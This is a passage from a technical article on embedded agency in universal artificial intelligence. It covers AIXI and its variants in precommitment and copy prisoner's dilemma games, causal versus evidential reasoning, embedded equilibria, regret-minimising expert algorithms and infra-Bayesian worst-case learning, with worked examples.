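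A commenter suggested another tactic, in which Rob runs hot in every round but still cooperates most of the time, so that its temperature no longer reveals its move. If Rob cooperates with probability $c$, Omega expects $2c$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Omega does better by cooperating whenever $c$ exceeds 1/2. At $c = 0.6$, Rob would earn 2.4 on average, more than it would by staying cool. Soares replied that he had in mind an Omega that visibly follows the fixed rule and would keep defecting against a hot Rob.

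### Whether these games are fair to AIXI

Some commenters objected that the winning program in the precommitment game succeeds only because its author knew how the game worked. Without that knowledge, a learner that could rewrite its own registers would probably replace itself with something useless before it understood Omega's test. Repeating the game gives AIXI-tl time to learn, but it doesn't help a learner that destroys itself in the first round. Soares answered that an intelligent program should at least be able to win, especially since Rob can read Omega's code. He didn't present a general learner that wins, and he said it wasn't obvious how to build one, or whether anyone could.

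Another commenter pointed out that people can't reprogram their brains or stop giving off heat either. Soares didn't think human limits were a reason to expect less of an ideal agent.

Other commenters blamed the way AIXI-tl was connected to Rob, and suggested sending its output to Rob's program registers instead of its motors. Soares replied that the machine might then stop being AIXI-tl after one step, and the theorems about AIXI-tl would no longer apply to it. To avoid this, one commenter proposed that AIXI-tl output a whole program, which it would treat as one very large action. The machine would save a backup of AIXI-tl, run the program and then reload the backup.

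This design seems able to pass Omega's test, because Omega checks only eight registers and the backup could be in a ninth. It would fail if Omega also required the other registers to be empty. The precommitment game therefore shows a fault in one way of connecting AIXI-tl to a body, which a different connection might avoid. A further comment was that AIXI-tl's guarantee covers only programs whose performance is formally proven, so the claim that it beats every program within its limits was too strong from the start.

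The longest argument was about whether AIXI could learn that it has a body. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds containing a robot that behaves very much like it. In some of these worlds, AIXI's outputs stop having an effect at some step and a successor program takes over. Some commenters thought AIXI could use hypotheses like these to learn what happens when its code changes.

Others replied that any such successor would be computable, so it couldn't be AIXI itself. To guide the first change to AIXI's code, the hypothesis would also need a lot of weight before AIXI had seen any such change. And when AIXI calculates the value of an action, it assumes that it will choose all its later actions in the same way, so it has no direct reason to protect the hardware that makes those choices.

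### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and know that they are copies. As before, each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

A decoupled agent models its surroundings as separate from itself, so its choice tells it nothing about what the other player chooses. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability $p$, its two options are worth

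$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{3}{4}p, \qquad \text{defect: } p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - p) = \tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Defecting is worth exactly 1/4 more for every $p$. Both copies defect, and each earns 1/4.

Now suppose that the agent expects the copy to make the same move as it does with probability $q$, whichever move that is. If it cooperates, it earns 3/4 when the copy matches it and 0 otherwise. If it defects, it earns 1/4 when the copy matches it and 1 otherwise. Cooperating is therefore better when

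$$\tfrac{3}{4}q > \tfrac{1}{4}q + (1 - q), \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

| Probability of a match, $q$ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, another common choice, the same calculation gives 3/4.

An agent that doesn't know the rules may cooperate for a different reason. If two copies of AIXI play repeatedly with the same percepts, every round fits the simple environment described earlier, in which the other player always makes the same move as AIXI. In that environment, cooperating gives a reward of 3/4 and defecting gives 1/4, so an AIXI that gave the environment enough weight would cooperate. It would be wrong about the mechanism, because its move doesn't cause the copy's move. An AIXI that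 knew the players moved at the same time and without affecting each other would rule this environment out and defect.

### Whether defecting is a mistake

The two calculations correspond to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and the agent's choice does not affect what the copy does at the same moment. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. An evidential reasoner facing an exact copy rules out the outcomes in which only one player defects, so it compares a payoff of 3/4 for cooperating with 1/4 for defecting.

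Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, side with the evidential theory. They observe that we can't say what an agent would have earned by acting differently without assuming something about what else would have changed. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies would have stayed the same. If two copies play each other, this means imagining that one of them is no longer a copy.

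They also cite the philosophers Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoners make choices that conflict over time, and Wolfgang Spohn, who defends cooperation by allowing for causal links between the players' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues leave aside other theories, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which they consider hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

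The defecting agent does nothing wrong by the definitions used so far. It predicts its copy correctly and plays a best response, and mutual defection is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 1/4 by changing its policy while the other's stayed fixed. The copy game therefore does not refute the claims about prediction, earnings and equilibrium, but it raises the question of whether the optimal value $V^{*}$, which holds the other player's policy fixed, is the right standard for judging an agent that faces its copy.

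A designer who had to choose one program for both players would choose one that cooperates, and a causal decision theorist could agree, because the designer's choice causes both moves. Causal decision theory and its rivals disagree only about what a program already running should do. Defecting is correct if the agent should consider what its own move causes, and is an error only if the agent should reason more like the designer.

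### Predicting actions and percepts together

An evidential agent needs beliefs under which its own action can be evidence. The most direct way to get them is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including the agent's actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI and reports that researchers usually assumed this approach would fail, but that nobody had proved it.

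Each of joint AIXI's hypotheses assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, a hypothesis $\nu$ gains weight if it gave that action a higher probability than the mixture $\xi$ did:

$$w(\nu \mid h a) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(a \mid h)}{\xi(a \mid h)}$$

In ordinary AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

The agent chooses its actions by maximising reward, and none of its computable hypotheses describes this process exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary chose them, and ask what joint AIXI can learn in the worst case. In their simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice.

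They adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from learning this rule. The probability joint AIXI gives to the correct reward never settles near 1, and the total probability it gives to the rewards seen so far shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way because, by dominance, the total probability it gives to the correct rewards stays above a fixed positive number, whatever the actions.

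A mixture of two hypotheses shows how updating on actions can interfere with learning. One hypothesis is right about the rewards and treats the actions as coin tosses. Its rival predicts every action with certainty but treats the rewards as coin tosses. Each gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens in a round, so if they start with equal weights, their weights are equal again after every round. Once the agent has acted, but before it sees the reward, the rival has weight 2/3. The forecast for the correct reward is then

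$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

in every round, for ever. If only the rewards counted as evidence, each round would halve the odds of the rival. In the full universal mixture, a third hypothesis would combine the right actions with the right rewards if a program could generate the actions. The adversary's sequence must therefore be one that no program can compute.

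The failure depends on Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the adversary chooses, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with random percepts, but they leave the question open.

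So the theorems show that the suspected failure occurs in the worst case for one version of the predictor, and rule it out for another version in deterministic environments. It is still unknown whether Joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, because its own policy might never produce the harmful sequence of actions. The theorems also don't cover opponents that read the agent's code or demand changes to it.

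Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the agent has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. They also see no reason to treat this agent's own actions as an adversary's, since its hypotheses are as powerful as it is. But the agent still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012, modeling the agent as just a set of bits inside the computation that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt its value as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

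### From predicting oneself to being part of the world

An agent can predict its own actions and still be decoupled. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one mixture over environments and another, its self-model, over the policies it might be following. At each step, it estimates the value of taking each action and then behaving as the self-model predicts, and it picks the action with the highest value. The self-model learns to predict these choices from the history, so although the agent plans only one step ahead, the future behaviour it predicts includes further improvements.

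Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under additional assumptions, one of which is that its class of policies contains its own policy. Catt and colleagues didn't prove that any particular class meets this requirement, but Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, later showed that a reflective oracle can supply one that does. Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about one from the other. If it knows the rules of the game, it defects against its copy.

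Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with a single prior over "universes", each of which specifies the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. An embedded agent updates this prior on its own actions as well as its percepts. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, counting each action as evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, both players always cooperate, and in the other, both always defect. Neither player's move affects the other's in either universe. But if the agent considers cooperating, it rules out the second universe and expects its opponent to cooperate too. The agent connects the two moves because it is uncertain about its world, including itself.

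Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment:

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{universe})}{w(\text{policy}) \times w(\text{environment})}$$

In the example all three weights are 1/2, so the result is 1 bit. If this quantity is zero for every universe, the prior is decoupled, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the embedded agent then behaves just like a decoupled one. If it is positive, the agent may also learn faster. In the example, the usual bound on the agent's total log loss is 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for an agent with separate beliefs about the two players. These are only upper bounds, and the actual losses can sometimes be equal.

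### A new equilibrium, and what it takes to cooperate

If players treat their own actions as evidence, a Nash equilibrium no longer describes where they end up. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is best according to its own beliefs, counting its action as evidence, and those beliefs correctly predict the actual course of play. In the ε version, the predictions may be off by up to ε.

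Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Embedded agents that play a repeated game eventually reach an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, for any ε above zero, if they know their own rewards, see all the moves and have a grain of truth about the whole universe, including themselves. Their beliefs must also give nonzero probability to every history and action, since otherwise an agent couldn't work out what an unexpected action would reveal. If the agents must also learn the rules, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, which allows the agents to have different but correlated information.

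Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be subjective embedded equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. To see which one the players reach, Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical embedded agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Neither agent knows that the other is identical. Each gives prior weight $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that they follow the same deterministic policy, and $1 - \alpha$ to the hypothesis that the opponent's policy is an independent draw from a common distribution. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would defect in the first $k$ rounds if the opponent did too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent follows the same policy is

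$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,m_k}$$

Each time the players' moves match, the evidence that the opponent is a copy grows, even if both players defect. This is because identical policies always produce matching moves, while independent policies match only by chance.

With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_k - \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - \beta_k)$ more than defecting, so the agents cooperate once $\beta_k$ exceeds 1/3. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 2/3, because if an independent opponent cooperates half the time, a 1/3 chance of facing a copy makes the probability of a match 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

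Take $\alpha = 0.15$ and suppose that $m_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.2:

| Rounds of mutual defection, $k$ | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy, $\beta_k$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | cooperate |

Both agents start to cooperate in round four. Every later match makes a copy more likely, so they never go back to defecting. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability of a copy never rises above about 0.21, so they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues use the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which $\beta_k$ must exceed 1/2. Even $\alpha = 0.15$ would not be enough then, since $\beta_k$ never rises above 0.47.

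Whether identical agents cooperate therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as a universe with two different ones. For example, if each policy takes 20 bits to describe, an identical pair might need little more than 20 bits and a particular mixed pair about 40. But the opponent could instead have any of about a million other 20-bit policies, and their combined weight of $2^{20} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-20}$ is comparable to the weight of the copy. A preference for short programs gives the copy hypothesis a non-negligible weight, but the size of that weight can depend on the universal machine.

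The equilibrium concept also shares a weakness with Kalai and Lehrer's result, which is that agents can keep false beliefs about actions they never try. Two agents with different programs may each believe that the other will match its move. Both then cooperate and see no evidence against this belief, even if either could have earned 1 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter notion, the embedded equilibrium. It requires the players to agree on a single distribution over possible universes, such as those in which a designer has given both players the same program. This distribution determines what an untried action would reveal. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

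### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

The convergence theorem requires the class of universes to include the one the agent is in. That universe contains the agent's own policy, so the grain of truth problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues can check the condition directly in the example with two identical agents. These agents either defect forever or defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate forever, and the example assumes that the class contains all these policies.

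Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions for agents with a universal prior. The first extends the reflective-oracle approach from environments to universes. The second replaces the oracle with a reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can query. A program can then describe a universe whose inhabitants use this same predictor to forecast one another, and the predictor gives that universe positive weight. The paper proves that such a predictor exists. With either construction, an embedded agent can have a grain of truth about a world that contains itself and others like it.

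These agents still choose only their actions. Self-prediction could help an embedded agent on Rob's hardware recognise that Omega will trade only with a different program, but the agent would also need a way to replace its own code to collect the \$100.

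## Methods that give up the single universal prior

An embedded agent still needs a prior that contains the truth, including the truth about itself. Expert algorithms and worst-case methods drop this requirement. An expert algorithm chooses among ways of acting, and its guarantee holds whatever the environment does. A worst-case method uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and assumes the worst about the rest.

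Two opponents from earlier sections are hard tests for both approaches: the evader in matching pennies and the grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Weighting experts by their results

An expert is any policy that recommends an action in each round. The exponential-weights algorithm keeps a score $G_i$ for each of $N$ experts, which is the total reward that the expert's advice would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. In each round, the algorithm follows expert $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Its regret is the best expert's final score minus its own expected total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard result limits the regret over $T$ rounds:

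$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

The proof follows the sum $W$ of the weights $e^{\eta G_i}$, which starts at $N$.

1. In a round where the algorithm expects a reward of $g$, $W$ grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta g + \eta^2/8}$. This is an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's.
2. After $T$ rounds, $W$ is therefore at most $N e^{\eta G + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $G$ is the algorithm's total expected reward.
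3. $W$ is also at least $e^{\eta G_{\text{best}}}$, because the best expert's weight is part of the sum.
4. Taking logarithms gives $G_{\text{best}} - G \le \ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ turns the right-hand side into the bound.

The proof holds however the opponent chooses its moves, as long as the opponent can't see the algorithm's coin flips for the current round.

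Suppose an algorithm plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies using two experts, one that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. Whatever the opponent does, one of the experts matches it at least 5,000 times. The bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.693 / 2} \approx 59$, so the algorithm's expected number of wins is at least about 4,941.

An evader that knows the algorithm can compute its probabilities and always show the side it is less likely to choose. But this keeps the two experts' scores within one point of each other, so the algorithm's probability of choosing heads stays between 0.494 and 0.506. Its expected number of wins is about 4,971, whereas a deterministic agent would win none.

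If the evader breaks ties in favour of tails, its moves in this match alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. An opponent with no computing power could therefore hold the algorithm to the same score by alternating in the same way. A Bayesian agent that knew the rules and gave this pattern a prior weight of 1/4 would lose at most two of the 10,000 rounds.

The algorithm would need an expert that can exploit the pattern. Suppose it gets two more experts, one that copies the opponent's previous move and one that reverses it. The bound rises only to 83, and the algorithm wins more than 9,900 rounds on average against the alternating opponent. With a million experts the bound is still only 263, but the algorithm has to run all of them in every round. The loss can be much smaller if some expert does very well. For predicting bits, *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995) shows that the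 smallest achievable worst-case loss is of the order of the square root of the number of mistakes the best expert makes.

Experts can also form a universal class. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, note that every program can serve as an expert, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. The universal prior is then over ways of acting, none of which has to describe the opponent correctly.

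### Regret when the opponent reacts

The guarantee compares the algorithm with experts who face the same sequence of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma this comparison is misleading, because the opponent's moves depend on the agent's. Against the grim trigger, two simple policies have these results over 10,000 rounds:

| Agent's policy | Grim trigger's moves | Total reward | Regret against those moves | Loss compared with steady cooperation |
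|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | cooperates once, then defects | 2,501 | 0 | 4,999 |
| Always cooperates | always cooperates | 7,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

Constant defection has no regret because defecting is the better reply to each of the opponent's moves when those moves are held fixed. But it earns about 1/4 per round, while cooperation earns 3/4.

An algorithm with low regret can't avoid this result. Each time it cooperates, it earns 1/4 less than it would have by defecting against the same move by the opponent. If always defecting is one of the two experts, the regret bound of 59 means the algorithm can cooperate in at most about 235 of 10,000 rounds on average. This limit applies even if the opponent would reward cooperation forever.

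Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the agent secretly plays another. They define policy regret instead. Let $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the agent's reward in round $t$ if its moves so far are $a_1, \dots, a_t$, including the effects of the opponent's reactions. In terms of rewards, the policy regret compared with the best constant action is

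$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \dots, a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary regret has $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a)$ in the first sum. For the two policies in the table, policy regret is the last column.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that an algorithm with little policy regret can still have large ordinary regret. Against the grim trigger, an algorithm with little policy regret must cooperate in nearly every round, and each of those rounds adds 1/4 to its ordinary regret.

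Policy regret is a more sensible standard, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that targets an action the algorithm may choose in round one and, if the algorithm chooses it, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. With two actions, the algorithm must choose one of them with probability at least 1/2, and the opponent can target that one, so the expected policy regret is at least about half the number of rounds. The algorithm's ordinary regret is zero, because its later moves don't affect its losses.

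Another of their examples is closer to the evader. The opponent copies the calculations of EXP3, a version of exponential weights for agents that see only their own rewards, and gives each action a loss equal to EXP3's probability of choosing it. With two actions, EXP3 ends up choosing each about half the time and losing about 1/2 per round. If the agent had always chosen the same action, the copied calculation would have shifted probability away from that action, and the loss per round would have fallen towards zero.

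An agent can achieve low policy regret against opponents whose reaction depends only on the agent's current move and last $m$ moves. Arora and colleagues modify any algorithm with low ordinary regret so that it repeats each chosen action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and receives only the batch's average reward. The opponent's reactions in the first $m$ rounds of a batch may still reflect earlier moves, but in the remaining rounds the opponent responds only to the repeated action.

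Because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, a ten-round batch of cooperation earns an average reward of at least 0.675 per round, and a batch of defection earns at most 0.325, whatever the agent did in the batch before. The agent therefore comes to prefer cooperation. For EXP3 with suitable batches, policy regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. With two actions and an opponent that remembers one move, the main term of the bound is about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds and about 43,000 over a million. The result doesn't apply to the grim trigger, because its memory has no limit.

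### Following each expert for longer

Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo had already designed an algorithm for opponents that react. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, they judge each expert only by what it earned while the algorithm was following it, and they follow it for longer each time. The algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase $i$, with probability $1/i$, pick an expert at random. Otherwise pick the one with the highest average reward so far.
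2. Follow that expert for one round if this is its first phase, two rounds if it is its second, and so on.
3. Update the expert's average reward and start the next phase.

De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against every opponent, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as the long-run average of any expert during the phases when the algorithm followed it. If one expert tosses a fair coin, the algorithm therefore averages at least 1/2 in matching pennies, even against the evader. The always-heads and always-tails experts lose every round to the evader, so the algorithm comes to rely on the coin-tossing expert.

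To compare the algorithm's reward with what an expert would have earned alone, de Farias and Megiddo must assume that the opponent is flexible. An opponent is flexible with respect to an expert if the expert's average reward over the next $s$ rounds approaches a fixed value as $s$ grows, at a minimum speed, whatever happened earlier. If the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert, the algorithm does at least as well in the long run as the best expert would have done alone. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect", so the algorithm learns to cooperate with it.

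Such a guarantee is impossible without flexibility. One of their examples is an opponent in matching pennies who tosses a coin for the first $s$ rounds. If the agent's moves in those rounds match a secret string, the opponent shows tails from then on. Otherwise, the opponent keeps tossing the coin. An expert who plays the secret string and then the winning side earns the maximum from round $s + 1$ on, but an algorithm that doesn't know which expert this is can't find out in time. If $s$ is 20, guessing at random finds the string about once in a million attempts.

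The grim trigger isn't flexible either, because steady cooperation earns 3/4 a round before the first defection and 0 after it. Like a Thompson sampler, the algorithm will eventually defect. With the same two experts, it has about a 95% chance of trying "always defect" within the first 10,000 rounds.

The algorithm also responds slowly to the punishment. If it has cooperated for 1,000 rounds before the first defection, the cooperating expert has an average reward of 0.75. The algorithm then has to cooperate for about 2,000 more rounds, with no reward, before that average falls to the 0.25 that defection earns.

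In a second paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo relax the condition. They define an expert's value as the highest long-run average reward it can secure whatever the history. Against the grim trigger, cooperation then has a value of 0 and defection a value of 1/4, so an algorithm that has provoked the grim trigger and earns 1/4 a round meets the guarantee. They argue that some environments force every non-trivial learner to make fatal mistakes, so making one isn't necessarily a weakness of the algorithm.

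The second paper also examines how much to explore. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of phases that the paper's bound requires grows exponentially if the exploration probability is $1/i$, but only polynomially if the probability falls more slowly, such as $1/\sqrt{i}$. Exploring at a small constant rate lets the algorithm detect changes in the opponent's behaviour, but causes a small permanent loss.

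### A Bayesian learner and an expert learner in the same games

Poland and Hutter compared the two approaches experimentally. Their Bayesian agent assumed that the opponent's next move depended only on both players' moves in the previous round, with unknown probabilities. It planned up to eight rounds ahead. To encourage exploration, Poland and Hutter had the agent treat a reward of 16 as possible for outcomes it hadn't seen, although the highest real reward was 4.

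The other learner, called Follow or Explore (FoE), used 16 experts, each a table that gave one action for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. FoE follows its chosen expert for longer and longer stretches and explores less often over time. In the long run, its average reward is at least as high as any expert would get in the situations FoE itself created. The bound on the shortfall after $T$ rounds shrinks only as $T^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

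The learners played five two-action games against fixed opponents and each other. Matches with FoE lasted 20,000 rounds, while 100 were usually enough for the Bayesian agent. The games were matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, and three coordination games. In stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but defecting is safer. In chicken, each player wants the other to do the work, and both get nothing if neither does. In battle of the sexes, the players want to meet but prefer different places.

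| Game and opponent | Bayesian agent | FoE |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, opponent cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row | doesn't learn to cooperate | learns to cooperate |
| Stag hunt, opponent cooperates only after two in a row | doesn't learn to cooperate | learns to cooperate |
| Chicken or battle of the sexes, opponent yields only after three rounds of insistence | gives in | gets its preferred outcome |
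| Chicken or battle of the sexes, against each other | usually gets its preferred outcome | usually gives in |
| Matching pennies, alternating opponent | learns to win | learns to win |

FoE explored more thoroughly, but the Bayesian agent learned much faster, which let it impose its preferred outcome on FoE while FoE was still playing almost at random. The Bayesian agent failed largely because its planning was limited. Under its prior, three cooperative moves in a row were unlikely to pay off, so it would have had to plan much further ahead to find a reason to try them. In stag hunt, planning nine rounds ahead instead of eight was enough to make it cooperate with the opponent in the table.

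Neither method reliably produced cooperation among learners. Two copies of FoE usually ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and so did FoE and the Bayesian agent when they played each other. In matching pennies, two identical Bayesian agents always made the same move, so the player who wanted to match won every round.

These results come from very small classes and a few opponents, none of which was an evader or the grim trigger. Poland and Hutter used only opponents whose behaviour lets a learner recover from any mistake, so the experiment does not show how much a learner can lose by exploring when a mistake is permanent.

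### Hypotheses that leave part of the opponent open

In 2016, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different response to the grain of truth problem. An agent can't simulate an opponent as complex as itself, but it may notice some regularities in the opponent's behaviour. She therefore suggested using incomplete hypotheses, each of which describes some features of the environment and assigns no probabilities to the rest. For example, a hypothesis might require the second of two bits to differ from the first without giving a probability that the first is 1.

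Formally, an incomplete hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy kept the universal weighting by program length but applied it to programs that can leave choices open. The agent would then select a whole policy in advance by minimax regret. For each policy, it would find the distribution under which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

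Suppose that an agent in matching pennies wants to match, and knows only that the opponent shows heads with a probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.7. If the agent shows heads with probability $q$, it earns $0.6 - 0.2q$ when $p = 0.4$ and $0.3 + 0.4q$ when $p = 0.7$. The best possible rewards in the two cases are 0.6 and 0.7, so its regrets are $0.2q$ and $0.4 - 0.4q$. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 2/3$. Two other rules give different answers:

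| Rule | Probability of showing heads | Reward if $p = 0.4$ | Reward if $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with all values of $p$ equally likely | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both non-Bayesian rules give the agent a reason to randomise. They can also handle the evader without simulating it. The hypothesis that the opponent may show heads with any probability is true of every opponent, including the evader, and under this hypothesis an agent following either rule would flip a fair coin.

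Kosoy hoped that agents of this kind would converge to game-theoretic equilibria, but her proposal was a research programme and did not prove that they would. She and Alexander Appel later developed a related theory, infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent maximises its worst-case reward. Kosoy had rejected that rule in 2016 because of cases like an unfamiliar slot machine. If every payout rate is possible, the worst case is always that the machine pays nothing, even after it has paid well many times. The later theory avoids this problem by giving the agent many hypotheses, some of which guarantee more reward than others, and requiring it to learn what the true ones guarantee.

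*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains the worst-case rule with a bet on a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of red and black balls is unknown. The bet pays \$100 if the ball is red. If the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent will pay up to \$40 for the bet, and up to \$40 for the same bet on black. A Bayesian's highest prices for the two bets would have to add up to \$100. In experiments, people usually pay less for either bet than for the same bet on an urn they know is half red.

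The agent's learning problem is that it doesn't know which set of distributions goes with each action. For each action $a$, a hypothesis $M$ gives a set $M(a)$ of possible outcome distributions, and the opponent may pick a different member in every round, depending on the history. The hypothesis guarantees a reward per round of

$$v_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

Regret is $T v_M$ minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment that fits $M$. In matching pennies, the agent's action has to be the probability of showing heads, because an opponent that could respond to the side the coin shows would win every round.

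For classes with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy describes an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, or only logarithmically if the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to a much wider range of problems and, in the linear case, reduces the bound's dependence on the dimension $Z$ of the class from $Z^2$ to $Z$.

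They also cover tasks with $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, $S$ states and $A$ actions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their regret bound is $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$, compared with $H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}$ in earlier work. With ten steps, two states, two actions and a million episodes, the first formula gives 40,000 and the second about 1.6 million. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

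### What the worst-case agent gives up

Under the new bounds, the agent can earn more than its worst-case reward if the opponent is predictable. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee among them. If an opponent always shows heads, the hypotheses "heads at least 60% of the time" and "always heads" are both true, and they guarantee average rewards of 0.6 and 1. If both are in the hypothesis class, the agent learns to earn nearly 1.

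The loss comes from regularities that none of the hypotheses describes. Suppose the opponent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the worst-case agent has only hypotheses that limit the probability of heads in each round. This probability is 1 in some rounds and 0 in others, so the only true hypothesis is the one that allows anything. Over 10,000 rounds, the methods have these guarantees:

| Method | Wins against heads, heads, tails | Wins against its evader |
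|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent that knows the rules and gives the pattern weight 1/1000 | at least 9,991 | 0 |
| Exponential weights with two experts | at least about 6,608 | at least about 4,941 |
| Worst-case agent with limits on the probability of heads | 5,000 minus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ | 5,000 minus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ |

The expert algorithm does better than the worst-case agent's guarantee here because it competes with the best fixed action in hindsight, which is to show heads every time. Kosoy acknowledges that assuming less about the environment means accepting a weaker notion of regret. Adding the exact pattern as a hypothesis would remove the gap, but the designer would have to include every pattern worth exploiting.

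In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-chosen incomplete hypothesis can protect an agent from the grim trigger. Suppose the agent assumes only that the opponent will cooperate as long as the agent has never defected. At $\gamma = 0.9$, steady cooperation is then worth 0.75 and defecting only 0.325 in the worst case, so the agent cooperates. This hypothesis covers the grim trigger, tit-for-tat and an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. The agent doesn't need to tell them apart, but like the Bayesian agent that never defected, it never learns to exploit the unconditional cooperator.

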